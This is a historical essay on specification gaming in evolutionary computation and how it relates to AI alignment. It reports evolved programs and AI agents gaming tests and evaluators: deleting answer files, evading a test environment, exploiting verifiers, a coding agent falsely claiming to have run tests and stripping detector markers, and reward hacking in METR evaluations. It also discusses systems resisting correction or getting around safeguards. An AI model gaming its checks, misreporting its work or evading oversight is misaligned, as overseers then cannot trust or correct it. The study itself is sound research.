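A random search can find far more loopholes than intended solutions. Suppose, for illustration, a loophole turns up once in ten thousand random candidates and the intended solution once in a billion. A million trials would yield about a hundred loopholes, with about a 0.1% chance of finding even one solution. For an even chance of a solution, the search would need roughly 690 million trials, which would also produce about 69,000 loopholes.

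Selection then multiplies whatever scores well. In Sims's experiments, the best 60 of 300 creatures typically survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with each survivor reproducing in proportion to its fitness. Suppose one survivor has a trick that scores 10, the other 59 score 1, and all offspring inherit the trick from a parent that has it. The trick spreads to about 36 creatures after one generation, 261 after two and all 300 after three.

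Real searches are more directed than the million random trials, because a candidate that partly succeeds can have offspring that do better. But this helps only if partial success raises the score. Half a leg may not make a creature any faster, whereas a slightly taller body falls slightly further and so scores higher.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The researchers wondered whether the robots would steer with small corrections, as in a well-known design, but many spun their way to the light. Spinning controllers turned out to fill a very large part of the space of possible controllers, and the well-known design only a tiny part. The spinning robots did reach the light, so they weren't exploiting a loophole, and spinning coped better with differences between individual robots. The experiment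 still supports the counting argument, because the search found the common solution rather than the one the researchers had in mind.

### Loopholes in the objective

Sims averaged his creatures' speed over ten simulated seconds. A tower 20 metres tall that topples and lies still moves its centre by about 10 metres, so it averages 1 metre per second, and a 40-metre tower averages 2. Creatures could therefore score well by being tall and falling over instead of walking. Some also somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

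The fault lay in the objective. The simulated gravity and the measurement of speed were both correct, and a perfect simulator would have given the towers the same high scores. To fix this, Sims first ran each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then started measuring. He took similar precautions in his swimming test. It gave extra weight to speed near the end, so that a single push at the start scored less, and it measured distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles scored poorly.

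A repaired objective can have its own loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before. They were long poles with heavy heads. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

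The evolved radio began with a similar attempt to improve a score. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady frequency, made from ten transistors and no capacitors. The algorithm ran on a computer that set switches on a circuit board and measured the real circuit, so there was no simulator. At first he rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to work with. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise:

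$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_T-|f_T-f|\bigr)&\text{if } f>60\text{ Hz}\\[2mm] a&\text{if } f\le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $f_T$ is the target of 25,000 Hz, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady output. The 60 Hz condition gives no credit for hum from the 50 Hz British mains supply, so the experiment did allow for one source of interference.

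Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each test took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, only 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals stayed steady for that long. The circuits used tracks on the printed board as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

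The score did not require the circuit to generate the signal itself or to keep it steady for longer than the test. Bird and Layzell do not describe any repair. They were more interested in the radio than in the failed oscillator. They argued that the radio was only the second device to construct a new sensor in a way resembling natural evolution. Webster and Husbands (2003), writing with the experimenters, later offered the radio as a model for interactive art. So the circuit counts as specification gaming if the aim is to build an oscillator, but someone studying how sensors evolve would count it as a discovery.

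Other circuits evolved on the board also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by 30%. These are cases of the fourth alignment problem, failure when conditions differ, because the circuits were scored using only one set of parts in one room.

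### Bugs in the simulator

Other exploits disappear once the simulator is fixed. Sims's early program calculated motion by a simple method whose errors built up when a body part moved fast, and some swimming creatures gained energy from these errors by twitching small parts rapidly. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision-handling fault that threw them into the air. Sims fixed both faults. The version he published estimates the error at each step and shortens the step when necessary. He could keep selecting for speed through water, which remained a reasonable measure of swimming.

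Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, encountered a fault of this kind in 1997. He was evolving programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls how hard they brake. Feldt's aim was reliability, as he explains in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998). If several programs written to the same specification fail on different inputs, a system can run them together and use the majority result. He hoped that evolution would supply such programs more cheaply than separate teams of programmers. He ran the evolutionary process five times at each of 16 settings and tested the resulting 80 programs on 10,000 cases, with aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes landing at 30 to 100 metres per second.

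According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. Computers store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for it can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. The evolved programs braked so violently that the calculated force overflowed in this way. The simulator then recorded no force, and therefore no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score.

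A basic physics check would have exposed the error. The highest energy in Feldt's specification was 88 million joules. Stopping an aircraft with that much energy within, for example, 300 metres takes an average force of about 290,000 newtons, whatever the program does, so a recorded force of zero could not be right. Correcting the calculation removes this exploit without changing the objective, a smooth stop.

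The distinction is less clear when the simulator supplies the objective. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their model of the forces between atoms supplied the fitness score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified fitness function, but a more accurate physical model would have fixed it. The test that separates a wrong model from a wrong goal puts this case with Feldt's brake, as a wrong model, because everyone agreed on what a good arrangement of real atoms would be.

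### Candidates that changed or evaded the test

An evolved program can also interfere with its own evaluation. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and the fitness of each changed program is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no items out of order. This is an ordinary loophole in the objective, and a test that the output contains the same items as the input would close it.

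In another GenProg experiment, the correct answers were stored in text files, and a program scored higher the closer its output was to them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though inspection showed that they were still broken. One had deleted the answer files when it ran. With no answers left to compare against, the scoring program gave it and every other candidate a perfect score.

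Deleting the files gave that program no advantage over its rivals, since they all got the same score, so a random change could have produced the behaviour without selection favouring it. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a tendency to tamper than it first appears, but it shows what happens when a candidate can alter the materials its evaluator relies on. In a third experiment the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In all three cases the researchers changed the fitness function or prohibited the behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

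Charles Ofria's organisms did gain from the way they behaved under test. Probably around 2001, when a related study appeared, he was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate tolerance of mutations from faster copying, so he tried to stop the copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

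The replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms in the population had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise, so they passed the test.

He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The rates still rose, though more slowly, because organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test. Suppose it then copies itself 1.5 times as fast as its rivals on average. While an ordinary organism doubles ten times, to 1,024 copies, the faster one doubles 15 times, to 32,768. Halving that number to account for the risk of elimination still leaves the faster organism with 16 times as many expected descendants.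 Finally, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent during normal operation and eliminated any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Ofria's experiment was the closest any of the three technical traditions came to a system that resists correction. His organisms made no predictions, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would avoid the off switch because it can predict how being switched off would affect its chess. Ofria's filter removed the fast copiers it could detect, which let the ones it could not detect spread. The account of the experiment presents this as a flaw in his setup, which he fixed so that he could study mutation. As far as the account shows, he did not go on to ask when systems in general would score better by escaping their overseers.

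Evolved programs can also become hard to change even when there is no test to evade. Researchers who bred computer programs in the 1990s found that the programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. This useless code protects a program's offspring. If a program has 50 working instructions and 50 useless ones, a random change to one instruction hits a working one half the time. With 950 useless instructions, it does so only 5% of the time. Because most changes to working code are harmful, a program with more useless code leaves more intact copies of itself, even though the population improves more slowly. In a related experiment, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, and it fell to zero.

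These cases only partly resemble the goal preservation that Soares and colleagues describe, in which a system keeps its goals despite a person trying to correct it. Here, a program's behaviour persists despite random damage. The cases look like the fifth alignment problem, but digital evolution researchers explained them in terms of mutation and inheritance.

### How the stories were collected

Most of these cases were little known outside the field for years. In 1994 Sims mentioned his precaution against falling over only briefly, when describing the test's design. The fuller story, with the towers and somersaults, comes from a collection that Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, released in 2018. A journal version followed in 2020.

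The organisers sent a request for stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted them into four categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the score differs from what the researcher meant
- unintended debugging, where a candidate exploits a fault in software or hardware
- results that exceed the researcher's expectations
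- convergence with biology, where digital organisms come to resemble living ones

Only the first two categories consist of exploits. Many of the other stories are about success. In one experiment, researchers asked for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground. They thought there were none, but the search found a way for the robot to walk on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often treated surprising results as "mere obstacles to be overcome" and passed the stories on by word of mouth. The problem could therefore be common knowledge among practitioners but almost absent from their publications. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why the stories went unpublished. Surprise is subjective and seems out of place in a scientific paper. The exploits usually had nothing to do with the question under study. And papers conventionally report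 the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one.

The collection cannot show how common exploits are. The organisers asked for surprises, which excluded uneventful runs, and they describe their selection as a "greatest hits". Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author, which gave people some reason to submit a good one. Nobody knows how many experiments the 90 submissions came from, so the share that produced a story worth sending could be 9% (if there were 1,000 experiments) or less than 0.1% (if there were 100,000).

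Other influences work in the opposite direction. Older researchers had retired and forgotten their stories, and some exploits must have gone unnoticed. Feldt looked for a fault because his results were suspiciously good, and Ofria looked for one because a rate rose when it should have stayed level. An exploit that produced a plausible, moderate improvement might have been published as a normal result. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as future work. They also say, based on long experience rather than measurement, that a gap between the intended and the actual objective is likely the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people.

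The collection does show that the exploits are varied. They come from independent groups working on robots, lenses, program repair, geology and video games over more than twenty years, so it is hard to blame them on one careless laboratory or one badly written simulator. This variety matters more to the history of alignment than the frequency of the exploits, because a problem can be general even if it is infrequent.

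### Who drew a general lesson

Some researchers had described the general problem long before 2018. In 1994 Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this an amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes several attempts to repeat his work on ordinary computers, and aims to warn others about the deficiencies of commercial physics engines. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presents his own examples as "bloopers", outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

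*Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) extended the warning about simulators to the objective. It quotes a saying already common among practitioners, "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it", where EA means evolutionary algorithm. Its example came from geophysics, where researchers infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard geological criterion. The search found layouts that satisfied it almost perfectly but consisted of chaotic piles of angular rocks, which no geologist would have accepted. The criterion had worked well enough when people applied it to layouts that were already reasonable.

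The saying attributes faulty scores to search itself, which favors solutions that exploit any gap in the objective, and implies that the next researcher will have the same problem. By the standard set for a precursor, practitioners had therefore posed the problem of the wrong objective by 1999, two years before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, though long after Wiener.

Feldt went further and put exploits to use. In 1998 he insisted that the environment which evaluates evolved programs must be free from errors, because it is a single point of failure for all of them. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what different requirements would lead to. It is cheaper to discover a badly stated requirement before anyone has built the product. His thesis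 concluded that the evolved controllers showed little promise for real fault-tolerant software, but that they could help engineers see where the problem was hard and how requirements traded off against one another.

By 2002 Feldt was describing evolutionary algorithms as ruthless exploiters of weak points in the software around them, and citing his earlier experiment in which evolution had revealed a fault. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) presented a tool that evolves tests instead of programs. It searches for tests that bring out unfamiliar behaviour in new software, so that the developer can check whether the behaviour is what she expected. Lehman and colleagues credit his work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which uses optimisation to test and improve programs.

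For the delivery robot, such a tool might search for rooms in which the robot scores well but behaves oddly. If it found the robot parked against the wall behind the desk, the designer would see that straight-line distance is the wrong measure. The tool shows her more of what she has asked for but does not identify which behaviour is wrong, so she still has to recognise the mistake herself.

Researchers in digital evolution did see a general problem, so the middle view's claim that alignment researchers were the first to look for common causes is too strong. But the digital evolution researchers saw the problem as a hazard of their method, and they advised designing the score carefully, looking at the results and repairing the test. That advice is sound while the candidates run inside a computer that the researcher can stop, as most of the field's candidates did. The outsiders asked what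 to do about a system capable enough to make looking and repairing difficult. Ofria's experiment shows that the field had material for that question, but its sayings and tools at the time concerned the score rather than the overseer.

In their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues finally relate their misspecified fitness functions to reward hacking and cite the alignment literature. They also recommend that practitioners think adversarially when they design a score. Alignment researchers had already been publishing on the subject for years, so the collection is evidence that the two fields were in contact, but not that digital evolution researchers recognized the problem first.

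### When a language model supplies the variation

Evolutionary search has since become more powerful, because a language model can write the variations. Instead of changing a program at random, the algorithm gives a model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. An automatic score still determines which programs survive. The model's suggestions are much more likely than random changes to include the intended solution. They may also be more likely to include a loophole, since a model that can read the evaluation code can write programs that exploit its weaknesses.

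In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves small programs for graphics chips and rewards them for running fast. The company reported very large speedups. After an outside reader tested some of the programs, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results in some cases. The company strengthened the evaluation and revised its claims. As with GenProg's missing files, a faulty program scored well because the comparison with the right answer had failed.

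*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions as possible parents. The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it had not run. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by scoring each version with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to, and still made false claims. Jeff Clune, who helped organise the 2018 collection, is a co-author, and this time the researchers reported the exploit in the paper.

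AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs for problems in mathematics and computing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a large set of mathematical problems and discusses its tendency to exploit a leaky verifier. A verifier can leak when it checks only selected points for a condition that should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $\cos(200\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid doesn't remove the loophole, since another function can pass at the new points and still be negative between them. A proof that covers the whole interval would remove it, and mathematics is unusual in that such a proof is sometimes available.

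Exploits have also begun to affect measurements of how capable a model is, outside evolutionary search. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. Sims could set aside a toppling tower and still measure how fast his other creatures walked, but METR's estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how it treats the exploits.

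## How independent the traditions were, and what they left out

When Lehman and colleagues connected their stories to reward hacking in 2018, alignment researchers had already been retelling one of those stories for four years. It is harder to establish what each group knew before then. If the three groups encountered the problem of wrong objectives independently, its cause is probably optimisation itself, but if two of them had read the third's work, all three may be reporting the same observation.

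### What the founders cited

Six of the 20 references in *Creating Friendly AI* are works of fiction, and most of the rest concern nanotechnology, evolutionary psychology or threats to humanity. Yudkowsky lists nothing on safe reinforcement learning, control theory or evolved exploits, although Heger's work on risk and Sims's work on virtual creatures were both published in 1994. One reference dates from 2002, so somebody edited the list after the text came out in June 2001, but probably to add works rather than remove them.

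The list does include one technical AI paper by someone else. In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for worth, up to about 999. One of the first rules it invented soon had nearly the top score. Lenat's group found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name as one of the discoverers. Such cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. The group eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it.

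Yudkowsky quotes this account at length, calls the problem "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI", and says that Lenat's problem and solution arguably marked the beginning of the field. So one of the supposed outsiders traced his own subject to a computer scientist's program from eighteen years earlier. Lenat also described a general type of cheating and explained why safeguards inside the program would not stop it, which went further than patching a score. However, Eurisko belongs to none of the three traditions, so this link to computer science is separate from any influence those traditions may have had on Friendly AI.

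Yudkowsky knew about evolutionary computation. He describes it as design by trial and error with no foresight, and complains that people venerate it. But he is discussing whether blind mutation is more creative than a human programmer, not how evolved programs can score well without doing the intended task.

Omohundro claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that the drives he described would appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", so he had little reason to study particular designs. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his presentation of the argument, takes its main theorem from economics and mentions genetic algorithms once, in a list of architectures whose differences did not matter to him. The talk lasted ten minutes, so it is weak evidence of what he had read.

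Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) refers in passing to an evolved exploit, Bird and Layzell's radio circuit, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. He had published the paperclip example eleven years earlier, so the circuit illustrated an argument he already had.

### The travels of one circuit

Soares and colleagues cited the same circuit in 2014, as did Amodei and colleagues in 2016. In the 2016 version, the circuit was supposed to keep time but became a radio that picked up a nearby computer. Part of Layzell's score rewarded any strong output, even noise. This makes the result much less mysterious, but the 2016 version omits it, along with the fact that the experimenters were pleased with their radio.

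Amodei and colleagues cited the circuit as one of several cases from unrelated fields, and inferred from this variety that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". The inference is stronger if the fields were independent, as they were here. Layzell wanted an oscillator and had no theory about misbehaving machines to confirm.

Alignment researchers repeatedly cited the same circuit, which suggests that they had limited contact with digital evolution. Practitioners in that field had a saying, in print by 1999, that an evolutionary algorithm will find any bug in a fitness function. Alignment researchers could have quoted this direct statement of the general problem, but they used an anecdote instead. People can repeat an anecdote without knowing the discussion around it, so its use doesn't show that they knew what the field had concluded.

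The related-work section of *Concrete Problems* describes the groups it credits with considering AI safety broadly. One verifies physical systems such as aircraft controls. Another is a "futurist community" of academics and non-profits, including FHI and MIRI, whose work the paper calls more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. The paper also mentions a 2015 open letter with 8,600 signatures, and refers readers to separate research on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy.

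Amodei and colleagues list neither control theory nor digital evolution among these communities, but they use both elsewhere in the paper. They compare one approach to safe exploration with H-infinity control. They also refer several times to reachability analysis, which is used to check whether a system can always return to a safe region under a known cautious policy. Control engineers did much to develop that method.

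The paper's acknowledgements show more contact than its citations do. They list Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author; Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher at FHI; and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on the paper. So by 2016 philosophers, independent researchers and machine learning researchers were commenting on the same drafts.

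### Contact, borrowing and relabelling

Two fields can look alike because researchers in each discovered the same problem independently, because one field borrowed an example or method from the other, or because someone later described old work in new terms. All of these happened in each of the three traditions, at different times.

| Tradition | Discovery without contact | Borrowing | Relabelling |
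|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reinforcement learning | Heger's work on risk, 1994 | Dai and colleagues use its constraints to train language models, 2023 | Amodei and colleagues include safe exploration in AI safety, 2016 |
| Control theory | Wiener on purposes, 1960; Doyle on robustness, 1978 | Amodei and colleagues draw on reachability analysis, 2016 | Perrier presents optimal control as central to alignment, 2025 |
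| Digital evolution | The saying about bugs in fitness functions, by 1999 | Bostrom and Soares and colleagues use the radio, 2014 | Lehman and colleagues connect faulty fitness functions with reward hacking, 2018 |

Dates alone show that the early engineers did not get their problems from Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom, but not that those three were uninfluenced by the engineers. The evidence for the second claim is Yudkowsky's reference list and the late arrival of the radio. This evidence is reasonably good for digital evolution but weaker for Wiener, who was famous and whose warning could have reached people who never read him.

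Of the relations between these traditions, relabelling is the easiest to mistake for discovery. Doyle was not worried about machines with bad goals, and his work on regulators did not become an alignment result when someone noticed the resemblance. A new label can still be correct, as it was when safe exploration came to be called AI safety. The problem was the same in 2016 as in 2008, and the new label changed only who was likely to read about it.

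Histories of alignment tend to follow citations, which lead from the outsiders to the people they read. The chapter by Burden et al., for example, covers early ideas from Turing, Good, von Neumann, Vinge and others, but that part does not mention Wiener, who had stated the problem of the wrong objective more exactly than any of them.

### What independent discovery would prove

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, argued in 1961 that several people usually make the same scientific discovery independently, and that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. He thought that other people had often been close to the same result and stopped when they learned that someone had published it.

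On this view, independent discoveries are mainly evidence of how common the problem is. Suppose each of three groups had a 1% chance of noticing that optimisers exploit faulty objectives. The chance that all three would notice independently is one in a million. If the problem is so common that each group had a 50% chance, it is one in eight. Three independent discoveries therefore favour the 50% hypothesis by 125,000 to 1. If two groups copied the third, there is only one discovery to explain, and the ratio falls to 50 to 1.

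Both calculations assume that someone chose the groups before knowing what the groups had found. Someone who searches 300 research communities, each with a 1% chance of noticing the problem, should expect to find three that did. Safe reinforcement learning, control theory and digital evolution appear in this history because they met such problems, so the evidence is much weaker than 125,000 to 1. Merton had a related complaint about historians who search old texts for faint anticipations of ideas they already know. He distinguished earlier writers who worked out an idea from those who only foreshadowed it.

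The groups also drew on a common source outside science, stories about wishes granted literally. Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", and Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie that grants requests exactly as worded. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed "Devil's Contract" scenarios, including one where an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing material. People who grew up with such stories were prepared to see machines as following instructions literally, so their interpretations were less independent. But the stories cannot explain why Sims's creatures fell over or Layzell's circuit became a radio.

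Even if the traditions discovered the problem independently, that would not settle who deserves credit. One group could have understood it clearly while another only touched on it, and one could have found it forty years after another.

### Russell, Abbeel and the first law of robotics

Some people worked on both sides, and Stuart Russell is the clearest case. He and Norvig already asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the 1995 first edition of their textbook. A few years later he helped found inverse reinforcement learning, though not for safety. In 2014 he credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the substantial arguments about survival and resources, and he then applied inverse reinforcement learning to safety.

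The result was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell published in 2016 with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. In this setup, a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore does better by learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. The paper opens with Wiener's 1960 warning. Amodei and colleagues saw the approach as one way to limit side effects and to keep a robot from blocking its own shutdown, but thought practical systems were still a long way off.

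Russell's work before 2000 is therefore evidence that computer scientists were developing a way to find out what people want. His work after 2014 is not independent evidence that they saw the danger of resistance, because he credits that argument to an earlier source. Abbeel also links the technical fields, having worked on apprenticeship learning in 2004, safe exploration in 2012, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 and Constrained Policy Optimization in 2017.

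An earlier computer science paper is harder to reconcile with the outsiders' case. In "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked how to make software agents obey Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm people. They posed four questions: how to define harm, how an agent can avoid it without endless computation, what the agent should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

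Their agents were planners, programs that work out a whole sequence of actions in advance. Such an agent, told to free some disk space, might delete files that its owner needs. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of instruction to prevent this. Let $C$ be a condition that holds at the start, and let the plan lead through the states $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$. In simplified form, the instructions require

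$$\text{dont-disturb: } C \text{ holds in every } w_i,\qquad \text{restore: } C \text{ holds in } w_n$$

For the delivery robot, "the vase is whole" would be a condition not to disturb. "The fire door is closed" would be one to restore, since the robot may open the door as long as it closes it again. Like the limit on bumps, these instructions express something that a single reward expresses badly, and *dont-disturb* forbids breaking a condition for any amount of reward. They also share the limit's weakness, because somebody has to list the conditions, and a recording that nobody listed gets no protection.

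Weld and Etzioni, both computer scientists, described side effects as a general danger of autonomous agents at the main AAAI conference, seven years before *Creating Friendly AI*. Both works drew on Asimov, but *Creating Friendly AI* lists one of his stories in its references and not Weld and Etzioni's paper. Weld and Etzioni called on their colleagues to take up the problem, but few seem to have done so, since Amodei and colleagues still found little earlier research on side effects in 2016.

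### Where control theory belongs

Control theory is imperfect evidence against the outsiders' case, because it grew up largely in engineering and applied mathematics. It can show that alignment had technical roots, but not that they were in computer science. The phrase "outside computer science", taken literally, fairly describes Doyle at Honeywell.

Describing Wiener as an outsider to computer science is less meaningful, because the first computer science department in the United States opened at Purdue University in 1962, two years after his article. His main example, a program that learned to play checkers, would have counted as computer science in any later department.

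The boundary also became less clear over time. Reinforcement learning took its central model from Bellman, a mathematician who worked on control. In 2002 the computer scientists Perkins and Barto brought Lyapunov functions into the field, and Geibel and Wysotzki tested their own method on a tank problem from the control literature. Much of safe reinforcement learning is built on concepts from control theory, although it was mostly developed in computer science departments and journals.

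The case for roots in computer science therefore has to rest on other evidence: Lenat's Eurisko, Weld and Etzioni's planners, safe exploration, and part of digital evolution. Digital evolution counts only in part because it drew on several disciplines. The 2018 collection includes contributors from institutes of biology and agricultural research as well as from computing departments and AI companies.

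### Resistance to correction

Researchers in the three traditions wrote little about systems with a reason to prevent their own correction. They assumed that they could stop a run, replace a controller or change a score, and they were nearly always right. Lenat came closer to the problem when he saw that Eurisko's rules had access to any safeguard written into the program. He explained why the rules could interfere with safeguards, but did not address whether a system would have a motive to do so.

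By 2016 machine learning researchers were also discussing the motive. Amodei and colleagues write that when a person supplies the reward, an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. They also show how a remedy for side effects could create a conflict with people. Suppose that, to keep the delivery robot unobtrusive, its designers deduct a point at every step for each object out of its original place. If a colleague moves five chairs for a meeting, the robot loses five points per step. It can stop the loss by putting the chairs back, or prevent it by keeping her out of the room.

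A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then not penalized for the chairs its colleague moved, because the colleague would have moved them anyway. But doing nothing is not always harmless, as Amodei et al. point out with the example of a robot carrying a heavy box. They had already read MIRI's work, so their discussion is a sign of contact with it rather than a separate discovery.

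### Systems more capable than their overseers

In all three traditions, people have an advantage over the system they design or study. In control theory, the engineer has knowledge of the plant that the controller lacks. Safe exploration depends on a similar advantage. Hans and colleagues' backup policy, for example, protects the turbine because the learner cannot rewrite it. In digital evolution, the researcher can take as long as needed to inspect a winning solution that looks suspicious.

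Yudkowsky ruled out this kind of protection from the start. He wrote that a design for Friendly AI may not rely on the system having limited intelligence or believing false information, and should cautiously assume that nobody can restrain it by force. He accepted that Lenat's sealed-off code had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it would keep working. Omohundro suggested that a system that cannot change its own code might get around the restriction by building another agent to do the forbidden computation, or by adding a new layer of software on top of the old one and changing that instead.

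Burden et al. summarise Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as the claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The thesis was his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to behave this way would also be clever enough to see what its designers meant. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction and planning. A better planner may understand that nobody wants the parcels thrown and still throw them if that earns the most reward. The engineers did not need such a thesis, since nobody expected a regulator to develop moral judgment.

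The outsiders asked what would happen once systems were no longer easy to correct, and none of the three technical traditions had a result about that. Engineers could reasonably leave the question out while their systems were simple. Amodei and colleagues observe that reward hacking may not arise in such systems, or that designers can correct it as they go without much harm. They also thought that arguments about superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, as parts of the outsiders' texts are.

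### Whose values count

Every formula in the three traditions starts from a reward, cost, limit or fitness function chosen by a single designer. The person whose recording the delivery robot spoils had no say in choosing the limit.

The usual definitions of alignment also leave open whose values a system should follow. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, and these can disagree. Yudkowsky noted in 2001 that twenty futurists would give twenty different accounts of a friendly machine. He thought that facts could settle some of the disagreement. In his example, two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, but both want fewer accidents, so a traffic controller can pick whichever side is safer.

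Other disagreements survive any amount of information. Suppose three colleagues rank three routes for the robot:

| Colleague | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | lobby | corridor | courtyard |
| Ben | corridor | courtyard | lobby |
| Chloe | courtyard | lobby | corridor |

Two of the three colleagues prefer the lobby to the corridor, two prefer the corridor to the courtyard, and two prefer the courtyard to the lobby. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no single reward can represent them. Omohundro uses a similar cycle, between Memphis, New York and Chicago, to show how an irrational agent wastes its resources by driving endlessly from city to city. Here each colleague is rational, and the cycle appears only when the robot tries to obey all three by majority vote.

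In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. Burden et al. object that he did not say how much agreement is enough. He did raise the question of how to combine people's wishes, but it was not new. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described voting cycles in 1785, and economists had studied the problem in depth since the 1950s. Most of the earlier work on this part of alignment lies outside computer science.

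### Do Ofria's organisms count?

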